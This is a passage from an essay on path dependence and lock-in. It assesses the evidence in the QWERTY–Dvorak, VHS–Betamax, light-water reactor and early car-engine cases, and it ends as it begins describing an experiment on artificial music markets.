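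Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) dispute this history in *The Fable of the Keys*. They examined competition among keyboards in the years when QWERTY became dominant, along with later typing experiments, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In a text that Dietz (1999) reposted in *The Myth of the Superiority of the Dvorak Keyboard*, they add that QWERTY won its share of the early typing contests. If so, the Cincinnati contest was one result among many and probably didn't settle the market.

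The contests are weaker evidence about the layouts themselves. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, cite observers of the time who thought that the machine's mechanics, not the typist, limited speed once someone had learned to touch type. David's argument requires only a modest early lead for QWERTY among touch typists, which the spread of training could then enlarge, so it doesn't depend on the Cincinnati contest.

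### Was QWERTY a good design for the 1870s?

Galbraith and Kay read about 600 letters and other papers belonging to James Densmore, Sholes's partner, and found that the inventors were constantly concerned with speed. In 1877 Sholes wrote that he was prepared to believe the machine could reach 200 words a minute. Many people nevertheless believe that he designed QWERTY to slow typists down, and Parkinson (1972) states this outright in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*.

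Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, tested two other stories by calculating how likely the layout would be if someone had placed the letters at random. According to one story, Remington wanted salesmen to be able to type the product's name quickly from a single row. "Typewriter" uses seven different letters, and the top row had room for ten of the 26. The chance that all seven landed there is

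10/26 × 9/25 × 8/24 × 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,500. Kay concluded that the arrangement was very probably deliberate. This is too strong, because the calculation rules out only a random shuffle, and Sholes started from the alphabet and moved letters for other reasons. People had also noticed the word before anyone worked out the odds. In the 2025 article, Kay and Galbraith themselves call the sales story unlikely.

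The other story is that Sholes used a list of common letter pairs, such as TH, to keep their typebars apart. His machine had 44 typebars hanging in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Each bar has two neighbours among the other 43, so a random layout has a 41/43 chance of separating a given pair. The chance that it separates all the pairs on a list of twelve is about (41/43)¹², or 56 per cent (Kay's paper gives 52), so the list would have been of little use. Even an alphabetical keyboard on the same machine separates every pair on the three lists of common pairs that Kay collected.

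Typebars for keys from neighbouring rows alternated around the circle, so numbers and punctuation marks separated twelve of the letters, including E, R, T and I, from every other letter. The other fourteen had to sit next to one another. To count the rare pairs, Kay searched the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours. The count for the later Dvorak layout comes from Galbraith and Kay.

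| Layout on Sholes's machine | Neighbouring pairs in the book | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | One in about 1,000 words |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | One in about 60 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | One in about 26 words |

Kay infers that Sholes looked for letters that rarely occur together and put them side by side. That would explain why A, the only vowel with a letter as a neighbour, sits beside Q. The counts are good evidence that QWERTY suited this machine far better than the other two layouts. They are weaker evidence for Kay's claim that QWERTY was nearly optimal, because he tried only a few alternatives and counted neighbouring letters in a text instead of jams on a working typewriter.

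Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY layout in a drawing but claims no rights over it, although inventors could patent keyboards and August Dvorak later did. Galbraith and Kay think Sholes was protecting a trade secret, his rule about rare pairs. A patent claim would have revealed the rule, while the drawing stopped anyone else from patenting the layout. Rivals who copied the keyboard but not the arrangement of typebars would have had jams and not known why.

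The main evidence that Densmore and Sholes kept their layout as a valuable secret is that hundreds of letters about the typewriter hardly mention the keyboard. But people also say little about things they consider unimportant. In November 1872 Densmore told his stepson that he was having to "unlearn as well as learn" the new layout, and that the change made little or no difference. He and Sholes were still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877. They may have been keeping a secret, but the letters are just as consistent with their thinking that the layout didn't matter much.

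In 2011 Kay thought QWERTY's design supported David and Arthur, because it was an excellent solution to a problem that no longer exists. In 2025, however, he and Galbraith argued that a deliberate, efficient design is not an accident of history and so not a case of path dependence. Kay's earlier conclusion seems right, since a sensible choice can outlast the reasons for it, as FORTRAN did. But Galbraith and Kay also argue that people keep QWERTY because it is still a good layout, and whether it is depends on how it compares with its rivals on modern machines.

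### Is the Dvorak layout faster?

August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented his layout with W. L. Dealey in 1936. He put the vowels on the left of the home row and the most common consonants on the right, so that the hands would often alternate. About 70 per cent of typing falls on the home row with his layout, compared with 32 per cent on QWERTY by Dvorak's count, as reported in TIME.

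Dvorak's own early studies are of little use. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their case published in the magazine *Reason*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Dvorak compared seventh and eighth graders at a University of Chicago laboratory school with students in ordinary high schools. The two groups also took different tests and had classes of different lengths.

Dvorak's students did well in typing contests. Parkinson reports that nine of them won twenty awards in 1935. TIME described four of his University of Washington students beating the other college entrants in Chicago, though the best typist there was a Cleveland high-school student who reached 96 words a minute. Dvorak trained the students he entered, so we can't tell how much of their success came from the layout rather than from talent and coaching.

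The most influential evidence came from the US Navy in 1944. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard* (Bigler, 2003), they needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed. After 83 hours they had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent from a starting speed of 29 words a minute. The Navy's researchers concluded that retraining would pay for itself within ten days, a claim that David repeated in 1985. Parkinson says that the Navy then tried to order 2,000 Dvorak typewriters but that the Treasury's purchasing division refused.

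The ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with the others. A typist who loses 83 hours to training and then produces 75 per cent more needs 83/0.75, or about 111 hours, to make up the loss. That is nearly fourteen eight-hour days of continuous typing, before counting the cost of the trainers and machines.

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy report at all, and suspect that some of those who cited it had never read it. They eventually located a copy with a group called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, and found several serious faults:

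- Nobody recorded how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak group had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard, so its members might have improved quickly with any training.
- The researchers scored the groups differently. For the Dvorak typists they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three people had scored zero at the start.
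- The foreword mentions two earlier experiments that the Navy's researchers set aside as not "truly fair tests".

Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The measured gain was about 8 words a minute, so without that averaging it would have been perhaps 15, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. Averaging the last four tests also understated the QWERTY gain, but nobody can tell by how much. The scoring therefore explains a good part of Dvorak's advantage, and the way the Navy picked the typists could explain whatever remains.

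Dvorak's role makes the study harder to trust. He was a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and he owned the patent on his keyboard. The report names no authors, but Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor, said that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself. Foulke said the same in 1961, according to Galbraith and Kay.

Strong ran the next important test for the General Services Administration, which was considering the Dvorak layout for federal employees. TIME's *Goods & Services* (1955) reported beforehand that Dvorak was supposed to make the average typist 35 per cent faster. Strong tested 20 typists and published the results in 1956. According to Bigler's summary, typists who retrained on Dvorak eventually matched their old QWERTY speeds but didn't exceed them, and further practice helped QWERTY typists more than it helped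 Dvorak typists of similar speed. The Dvorak group also made more errors in one-minute and five-minute tests. Strong advised the government not to switch.

Strong may not have been neutral either. A Straight Dope forum post, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which he opposed buying the new keyboards and said he had developed material for raising output on the standard one. A quotation in a forum post is weak evidence, but if the letter is genuine, he had taken a side seven years before he published. His study was better controlled than the Navy's, but 20 typists are probably too few to detect a small difference. Because the Dvorak typists already had QWERTY habits, the results help answer whether to retrain people, but not which layout a beginner should learn.

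Later researchers mostly found small advantages for Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three ergonomic studies that found advantages of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (1981), Norman and Fisher used a computer simulation of expert typing and found Dvorak about 5 per cent faster than QWERTY, which they thought too little to justify a change. But Yamada, who reviewed the research in 1980, estimated that Dvorak users were 15 to 20 per cent faster in short copying tests and faster still in routine work.

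Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY may even be better than Dvorak because it makes typists alternate hands more, which lets one hand move into position while the other types. They found that QWERTY typists alternate hands in six of the ten most common two-letter sequences and four of the five most common three-letter ones. But the result depends on which sequences one counts. In the ten most common pairs on the longest list in Kay's 2011 paper, the hands alternate in five with QWERTY and in seven with Dvorak. Dvorak does worse on three-letter sequences such as THE and AND because the right hand has to type two consonants in a row.

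### Would switching pay?

People who already type on QWERTY slow down at first when they switch to another layout. Anderson, Mirka and colleagues (2009) measured this early stage in *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves*. Sixteen people who typed regularly took about 40 seconds to copy a short passage on QWERTY and 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with Dvorak.

The researchers estimated that each doubling of practice cut the Dvorak time to about 79 per cent of what it had been. If that continued, a typist would get back to 40 seconds after about 430 repetitions, or seven hours. But three people in a second test improved more slowly, with each doubling cutting their time to about 86 per cent. At that rate, getting back to 40 seconds would take more than 5,000 repetitions and over 70 hours. The Navy's average of 52 hours falls between the two estimates.

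The table shows how long a typist would need to recover the 52 hours. It assumes that the typist works 250 days a year and would otherwise have spent all 52 hours on other work.

| Gain in speed with Dvorak | Hours of typing needed | Typing one hour a day | Typing six hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 per cent | 2,261 | 9 years | 18 months |
| 5 per cent | 1,040 | 4 years | 8 months |
| 15 per cent | 347 | 17 months | 3 months |

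For most people a gain of 5 per cent isn't worth the trouble, especially as many spend more time thinking about what to write than typing it. Galbraith and Kay cite a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists, who would notice little difference. A full-time typist might have recovered the cost within a year. An employer who paid for the training would have gained only if the typist stayed that long, and David uses this to explain why ordinary firms didn't try it. But the federal government, a very large employer of typists, did consider switching and decided against it because of Strong's results.

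Kay replied to Liebowitz and Margolis in 2011 that, in ordinary competition, a product even 5 per cent better at its main job should beat its rivals unless something protects them. This argument is strongest for beginners, who have no old habits to lose. Even a small gain would be worth having if they could count on finding Dvorak keyboards wherever they worked. They couldn't, so they learned QWERTY, and the next group of beginners faced the same choice.

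Computers have since removed part of the obstacle to changing layouts. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, and most modern systems let users rearrange the keys in software. Yet hardly anyone does. Galbraith and Kay take this as strong evidence that QWERTY persists on its merits. It does suggest that most users expect little benefit from a change, but even with free software they would have to relearn how to type, and other people's machines would usually still have QWERTY. A typist can learn both layouts. Bigler used QWERTY at work and Dvorak at home for several years, and reached 80 words a minute on QWERTY and 90 on Dvorak.

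### Was it a mistake?

The first question on the checklist for such cases is whether a rival was better at the time. When QWERTY became the standard in the 1890s, the rival was Ideal, since Dvorak's layout did not appear until four decades later. David's evidence for Ideal is the share of English words that its home row can spell, which doesn't measure typing speed. The early contests compared whole machines and their typists, so they don't isolate the effect of the layout. David's claim that the industry chose "the wrong system" therefore remains unproven, even if Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY.

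Buyers could not easily have known which layout would turn out best. In 1887 a trade journal was still advising typists to use only two fingers of each hand, so few people could have judged how well a keyboard suited all ten. If there was a loss, it was probably second-degree, meaning that nobody could have foreseen it. The possibility that the rival would have improved with equal use matters less here than for most technologies because a layout is fixed, though teachers might have found better ways to teach it.

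Whether a switch would have been worthwhile depends on the date. In the early 1890s far fewer typists would have needed retraining, but nobody had good evidence that another layout was faster. Today a change would probably not be worthwhile for most people who already type, unless the gain is much larger than 5 per cent. QWERTY is therefore a good example of path dependence but not of a costly error. Liebowitz and Margolis also go slightly too far when they call it about as good as any alternative, since the three ergonomic studies they cite all put Dvorak a little ahead.

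It is still unclear whether Dvorak is more comfortable than QWERTY, and how large its advantage would be for people who learned it first. Bigler says that the pain in his wrists and forearms went away after he changed to Dvorak, but we can't tell from one person's experience whether the layout was responsible, and the studies described here mainly measured speed and errors. A convincing trial of Dvorak's advantage would assign complete beginners to the two layouts at random, give both groups the same few hundred hours of training, and use teachers with no stake in the result. Such beginners are hard to find. Norman and Fisher recruited twelve self-described non-typists, and eleven of them still typed faster on QWERTY than on any of the three unfamiliar keyboards they tried.

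## Did the worse video recorder, reactor or car engine win?

Liebowitz and Margolis note that writers on path dependence have blamed historical accidents for giving people the wrong video recorders, nuclear power plants and cars, as well as the wrong keyboard. In each case one design took almost the whole market. Unlike a keyboard layout, a video recorder or an engine improves as engineers work on it, so whether the worse design won often depends on how good the losing design could have become.

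### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in Japan in the spring of 1975 and in the United States in February 1976. JVC, a smaller Japanese company, brought out VHS in October 1976, and the American company RCA started selling VHS recorders in the summer of 1977. Both machines recorded television programmes on half-inch tape, but neither could play the other's cassettes. The production figures in the table come from *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992).

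| Year | Betamax recorders made (thousands) | VHS recorders made (thousands) | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

Betamax production grew every year until 1984 even though its share kept falling. Liebowitz and Margolis put Betamax's world share in 1983 at 12 per cent, but that appears to be Sony's share alone. Including the other companies that made Betamax machines, it was 25 per cent. In 1988 Sony began making VHS recorders, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

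Many people believe that Betamax was better than VHS but lost anyway. IIASA's website, for example, describes Betamax as "technologically better". Arthur was more careful in a 1990 article that Liebowitz and Margolis quote. He wrote that the two formats started at about the same time with roughly equal market shares, and that luck and corporate manoeuvring tilted the market towards VHS. He added that if the claims about Betamax's quality were true, the market had chosen badly.

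The dates don't fit this account. Betamax had a lead of about a year and a half in both Japan and America, so if an early lead had been enough, Sony would have won. But the lead mattered less than it seems, because by the end of 1977 companies had made only about 1.1 million recorders of both types combined, less than 0.5 per cent of the 240 million made by the end of 1988. Sony also weakened its own installed base, because the two-hour Betamax it launched in March 1977 was incompatible with the one-hour model.

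The network effect between users was weak in those years too. Most early owners recorded programmes to watch later, which doesn't depend on which format other people own. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners bought no pre-recorded tapes. So when VHS overtook Betamax in 1978, buyers were still fairly free to choose between the machines on their merits.

The clearest difference was playing time. Sony made its cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC made a larger one that held more tape. The table shows the longest recording each format offered.

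| Date | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1975 | 1 hour | not yet on sale |
| October 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| March 1977 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| October 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| October 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| March 1979 | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |
| August 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

Liebowitz and Margolis think recording time decided the contest. An hour is too short for a film. RCA had told Sony so in 1974, after testing 200 recorders of its own design in American homes and concluding that customers needed at least two hours. In early 1977 RCA asked JVC's parent company, Matsushita, for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and reached four hours in about two months. VHS then overtook Betamax, and for most of the year in which it did so, it offered twice the recording time.

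A recorder gains playing time by running the tape more slowly, which makes the picture worse. JVC's staff objected to the four-hour machine for this reason. But the larger VHS cassette allowed a faster tape speed for any given playing time, so in principle VHS could offer a better combination of playing time and picture quality. Any difference in picture quality was small. Liebowitz and Margolis quote a review of tests by *Consumer Reports*, which rated the VHS picture better twice and the Betamax picture better once, and once found no difference. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS was not superior and may have been slightly worse.

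Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to how the companies behaved. Sony had started preparing its factory before it asked other firms to adopt Betamax, so it had little room to change the design. It turned Hitachi away as a licensee in 1975 and refused to build recorders for others to sell under their own names. JVC accepted Hitachi as a licensee, built recorders for other firms to sell, and let its partners help develop the format. Sharp, Mitsubishi and Matsushita also joined JVC. Matsushita invested so heavily that by 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group. General Electric, Magnavox and others chose VHS after RCA did, because they expected RCA's choice to become the American standard.

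The two explanations overlap, since RCA wanted long recordings and Matsushita had both the engineers to provide them and the factories to supply RCA. But playing time can't fully explain the outcome, because Betamax had a slightly longer playing time for five months in 1979 and its market share still fell.

Liebowitz and Margolis add that VHS won separately in America, Europe and Japan, which suggests that luck played little part. But the three wins were hardly independent, because the same Japanese companies supplied all three markets, and by 1978 JVC had signed up nearly every European brand not committed to Philips.

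Film rental came later. In 1978 RCA gave each buyer of its recorder two free pre-recorded cassettes from Magnetic Video, which went on to build 2.4 times as much copying capacity for VHS as for Betamax. By one estimate, VHS accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of American cassette dealers' revenue by 1980. Rentals then grew quickly, and each format's share of the cassettes in shops affected which recorder people bought. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won anyway, but that Betamax might have survived as a second format without the rental market. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market under altered conditions and found no critical mass beyond which a lead became irreversible.

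By the checklist for judging such cases, the choice of VHS was not a mistake. Betamax was no better for most buyers at the time, and RCA's home trial had already shown what they wanted. We know how Betamax would have improved with more use, because several large companies developed it for over a decade and the two formats usually copied each other's new features within months. Switching back would have gained users almost nothing. Some owners of the 26 million Betamax recorders did lose, because they found fewer and fewer films to play on them. This would be a case of excess momentum only if their losses outweighed what everyone else gained from having one format.

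### Light-water reactors

The nuclear case is harder to judge. In most reactors a moderator slows the neutrons released by splitting uranium atoms, so that they split more atoms, and a coolant carries the heat away to make steam. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched fuel, in which the easily split kind of uranium typically makes up 3 to 5 per cent instead of the natural 0.7 per cent. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb far fewer neutrons and allow a reactor to run on natural uranium, which appealed to countries with little enrichment capacity. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, and Canada developed a heavy-water reactor called CANDU.

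Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the success of light water reactors largely to the United States Navy. Submarines need a compact power plant, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, chose a pressurised water reactor, a light water design, for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. His group then supervised construction of a civilian plant at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957. When electricity companies began to order reactors, light water had a head start that its rivals never made up. Cowan writes that people consider light water inferior, and uses its history to illustrate Arthur's theory.

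The government also paid for much of the early work. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme, accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Power reactors received around 40 per cent of the AEC's research budget. The 1957 Price-Anderson Act limited what plant owners would have to pay after an accident. The study estimates that the value of this protection up to 2005 was at least equal to the AEC's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain.

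These subsidies explain why America adopted nuclear power better than they explain why it chose light water, since the liability limit covered every type of reactor and the AEC also paid for experiments with sodium, gas and molten salt as coolants. Light water gained more from two other kinds of help. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but gained experience and customers. The American government also supplied enriched uranium to Europe, which removed one reason for choosing reactors that ran on natural uranium.

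Experience with one design could keep out a better one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each doubling of the number of plants of a given design cuts the cost of the next one by 10 per cent. The first light-water plant costs 100, and the first gas-cooled plant would cost 80. Once 32 light-water plants have been built, the latest costs 59, which is less than the first gas-cooled plant would cost. The eighth gas-cooled plant would cost 58 and the 32nd would cost 47, but no single customer has a reason to pay for the early ones.

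However, American light-water plants didn't become cheaper to build in this way. Those finished in the 1980s cost several times as much as the early ones, even after adjusting for inflation, partly because safety rules changed during construction. Operators did learn to run them better, and output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum in the 1970s to about 90 per cent by the 2000s. So light water had increasing returns in operation but apparently not in construction, where a new design would have been at the greatest disadvantage.

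Some writers go further than Cowan. A blog post, *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), says that light water reactors blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical", and *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Britain, France and Canada did build alternatives, so there is some evidence to check these claims against.

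The evidence on cost is mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors save on enrichment and can change fuel without shutting down, and in the 1970s the station at Pickering, near Toronto, was among the most reliable in the world. But heavy-water reactors need a large stock of expensive heavy water. A pressure tube at Pickering burst in 1983, and in 1997 the owner took seven of its older reactors out of service because of poor performance. Gas-cooled reactors did worse. Britain ordered Dungeness B, the first commercial plant of its advanced gas-cooled type, in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983. France's state electricity company wanted to replace the country's own gas-graphite design with light water, and the government agreed in 1969. By then the American companies had more experience, so France's decision shows which design was cheaper to buy at the time, but not which would have been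 cheaper if both had been developed equally.

Whether the rivals were safer depends on the type of accident. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. A light-water reactor produces a lot of power in a small core, so the fuel can melt within hours if cooling fails, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The large mass of graphite in a graphite-moderated reactor heats up much more slowly. But when a light-water reactor loses its water it also loses its moderator, so the chain reaction stops. In a CANDU reactor, loss of the coolant speeds up the reaction slightly, and the operators rely on fast shutdown systems. Graphite can burn in air, as it did in a military reactor at Windscale in England in 1957. Natural-uranium reactors carry a separate risk because they are well suited to making plutonium for weapons.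 India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

In 2026 light-water designs make up more than four-fifths of the world's working power reactors. About one in ten uses heavy water, and India is still building more. Canada is refurbishing its CANDU reactors but has chosen a small light-water design for its new units at Darlington, Ontario. France closed its last gas-graphite reactor in 1994, and Britain's remaining gas-cooled reactors are due to close around 2030.

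Newer alternatives are at an earlier stage. A Chinese plant at Shidao Bay, which began commercial operation in December 2023, uses helium to cool fuel held in graphite balls. Its designers intend the fuel to withstand a loss of cooling without melting. The American company TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. Neither project has yet shown what such plants would cost if many were built.

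By the checklist, it is unproven that choosing light-water reactors was a mistake. Nobody showed in the 1950s that a rival was better for generating electricity, and a country with cheap enriched uranium had good reason to prefer light water. The Navy chose it for submarines, where size mattered more than the cost of power, so its choice does not show which design was best for civilian use. Heavy water had a long trial in Canada and India and proved a reasonable alternative, but not clearly a better one. It is unknown whether gas-cooled reactors of the Chinese type, or molten salt reactors, would have improved with equal use. If there was a loss, it was probably second-degree, unless a larger programme of trials in the 1950s and 1960s would have been worth its cost.

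### Steam, electric and petrol cars

In 1900 American firms made more steam cars than any other kind. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, gives the census figures: 1,681 steam cars with an average value of $682, 1,575 electric cars at $1,822 and 936 petrol cars at $938. In 1904 American firms made 21,692 cars, and by his account all but about 300 had petrol engines. Electric cars remained on sale in American cities until the First World War and then almost disappeared.

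Arthur used the three engines as an example of competing technologies in 1983, and he and others have suggested that steam might have won if events had gone slightly differently. In one account, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 1914 led American towns to close the horse troughs where steam cars took on water, and by the time engineers found a way to reuse the water, it was too late.

The dates don't fit this story either. The number of firms entering the American steam-car business each year rose from 8 in 1898 to 34 in 1901, then fell to 6 in 1904, a decade before the outbreak. A way to cut water use also already existed. In an American trial in 1902, most of the steam cars used between 80 and 115 gallons of water per 100 miles, but those made by White, which turned the steam back into water, used fewer than 10.

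Foreman-Peck attributes the early popularity of steam cars to American conditions. A steam car was cheap to make because it was simple and needed no gearbox, but it used more petrol than a petrol car because it burned the fuel to boil water rather than inside the engine. In one trial, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and petrol cars 16.1. Petrol cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon in America and perhaps twice as much in Europe, so European firms had less reason to build steam cars and improved the petrol engine instead. In France, 292 of the 322 firms that began making cars between 1895 and 1904 chose petrol and only 9 chose steam.

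His figures imply that a driver who covered 3,000 miles a year would have used about 170 more gallons in a steam car than in a petrol car, costing an extra $20 a year in America and $41 in Europe. Steam cars were on average $256 cheaper to buy, so fuel savings alone would have taken more than twelve years to repay the higher price of a petrol car in America, and about six in Europe. The cars also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that fuel prices are a better explanation of why Europeans avoided steam than of why Americans dropped it within four years.

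The rapid improvement of the petrol car probably mattered more. In French road races, whose results were public, average speeds rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900. A steam car was the fastest finisher in one race in 1897, but few other steam cars completed any of the courses. American makers then copied European petrol cars. As late as 1905, Henry Ford had a part from a crashed French car analysed to find out why its steel was so strong and light.

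Foreman-Peck draws two arguments against lock-in from this history, the first of which concerns increasing returns. The Locomobile steam car outsold every petrol car of its time but lost its lead. Petrol had also won before Ford began large-scale production of the Model T in 1908, so economies of scale in the factory can't explain its win. But increasing returns can also come from learning, and the races may have helped French engineers learn quickly.

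His second argument is that chance is an unlikely explanation for steam's loss in all four countries. If steam had an even chance of winning in each country, and engineers in each worked independently, it would lose in all four about 6 per cent of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). But if its chance in each was one in three, it would lose in all four about 20 per cent of the time. His own evidence about copying also shows that the countries were not independent, so one early success in France could have spread to the others.

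Steam cars were also improving when most firms stopped making them. Two of the three White steam cars in the 1902 trial used about as much petrol as the average petrol car. But they cost more than simpler steam cars, whose main attraction was their low price, and White had switched to petrol engines by about 1911. British firms kept making coal-fired steam lorries for much longer, because heavy petrol lorries used a lot of expensive fuel.

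### Why electric cars lost, and came back

The electric car was clean and quiet, but in the late 1890s it needed charging about every 16 miles, and its heavy batteries wore out within two years. A British estimate from 1900 put the running cost of an electric two-seater about 80 per cent above that of a small petrol car, without counting depreciation. Electric cars sold best in flat cities such as Chicago and Cleveland, and in New York, where the roads outside the city were too poor for most cars anyway. They lost this market as country roads improved and petrol cars got electric starters, which spared drivers the hard work of turning a crank.

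Foreman-Peck thinks these drawbacks are enough to explain the outcome, but other scholars put more weight on how companies and governments organised transport. In *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), the historian David Kirsch studied the companies that ran electric cabs in the 1890s from central garages, where staff changed the batteries between trips. He argues that electric transport might have survived as this kind of service, alongside petrol cars for longer journeys, if the largest cab company had not expanded too fast and failed. A similar firm in London began in 1898 and closed the next year.

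In a 2021 article, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen used statistics to relate early American car manufacturers' choice of engine to local conditions, including the supply of electricity. They estimated that an electricity grid 15 or 20 years further ahead could have tipped the balance towards electric cars. This is plausible for city driving, since only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920. But the estimate assumes that the same relationships would have held in a very different history, and an earlier grid would not by itself have made batteries lighter.

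The study also points to a large and visible cause, the slow spread of the grid, rather than a small accident. Anyone who knew about it could have predicted that electric cars would struggle outside the cities. The outcome could still have been path dependent, since electric cars didn't return when the grid later reached nearly every home.

The electric car eventually returned. By 2024 more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid. Governments contributed by subsidising electric cars and limiting exhaust emissions. The other main cause was the lithium-ion battery, which Sony first sold in 1991 for consumer electronics, and whose price fell by about 90 per cent after 2010. The dominance of petrol was therefore reversible, but it lasted roughly a century and weakened with help from the state and the consumer electronics industry. Liebowitz and Margolis mention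 a remark by Stephen Jay Gould and Joel Mokyr that societies, unlike biological species, can go back to solutions they once discarded.

The return of electric cars doesn't prove that the original choice was wrong. They might have come back sooner if carmakers had spent the century working on batteries. But submarines, forklift trucks and Britain's electric milk floats all used large batteries throughout the twentieth century, and petrol cars carried a small one. Companies in those markets would have paid well for a much lighter battery, yet they mostly kept using lead-acid ones. This suggests that extra demand from electric cars before 1914 would not have produced a modern battery quickly, although it might have brought one forward by some years. Carmakers' past work on engines may also have delayed their response once better batteries existed, which would fit the findings of the study of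 clean and dirty car patents.

By the checklist, steam was not clearly better than petrol in 1900 and had become worse for most buyers by 1904. Electric cars were better for short city trips and worse for nearly everything else. Nobody then knew how much petrol engines would harm the climate, so that harm can't make the choice an avoidable error at the time. Switching away from petrol almost certainly would not have paid for itself in 1920, but by the 2010s the gain from cleaner air and lower emissions was large enough for several governments to pay for the change.

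### Who chose, and what could they compare?

Buyers of video recorders could see both formats in the shops at similar prices, though manufacturers had already narrowed the choice from six designs to three. Early motorists had an even wider choice. Foreman-Peck counts 1,380 firms that entered the industry in four countries in ten years, and public trials compared their cars on speed, fuel and reliability. A few governments and electricity companies bought the reactors, ordering expensive plants years before anyone could see how they performed. The Navy had already chosen the design that suppliers knew best.

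The losing technologies were developed to different degrees, so the evidence about them varies. Betamax reached maturity, so its loss can be judged fairly well. Steam cars had about fifteen years of serious development, and electric cars stayed in specialised use until better batteries arrived. Heavy-water reactors have run for decades, but several other reactor types never got past a prototype or two.

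Liebowitz and Margolis wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a market that stuck with an error it could have fixed, and none of these three histories is a counterexample. But the case they had examined in detail was the video recorder, where the evidence is best and an error least likely. An error would be most likely, and hardest to find, where few people had tried the alternative. Properly testing a gas-cooled reactor, for example, would mean building a series of them at a cost of billions of dollars.

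## Do experiments and statistics find lock-in?

The keyboard, the video recorder, the reactor and the car each had one history, and a single history can't show how much the outcome depended on luck. In the earlier example of two competing technologies, A wins 40 per cent of the time, but a market that A won by luck looks the same afterwards as one it was certain to win. Historians also tend to pick cases that look odd. Suppose the better option won in 950 markets out of 1,000, and historians wrote about ten markets, all from the other 50. Every case they published would show a worse option winning, although this happened only 5 per cent of the time.

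The economist Dylan Minor, quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, says that researchers watching a live market "just get a snapshot in time". They can't be sure whether the market is tipping towards a single option or whether rivals will go on sharing it. Some researchers have therefore run the same market several times, and others have compared places that went through different events.

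### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only in who happened to arrive and in what order.

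The measure of a song's quality was its share of downloads in the group that couldn't see other people's choices. This share reflects what the audience liked, not musical merit.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they placed the songs at random in a grid. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity easier to notice.

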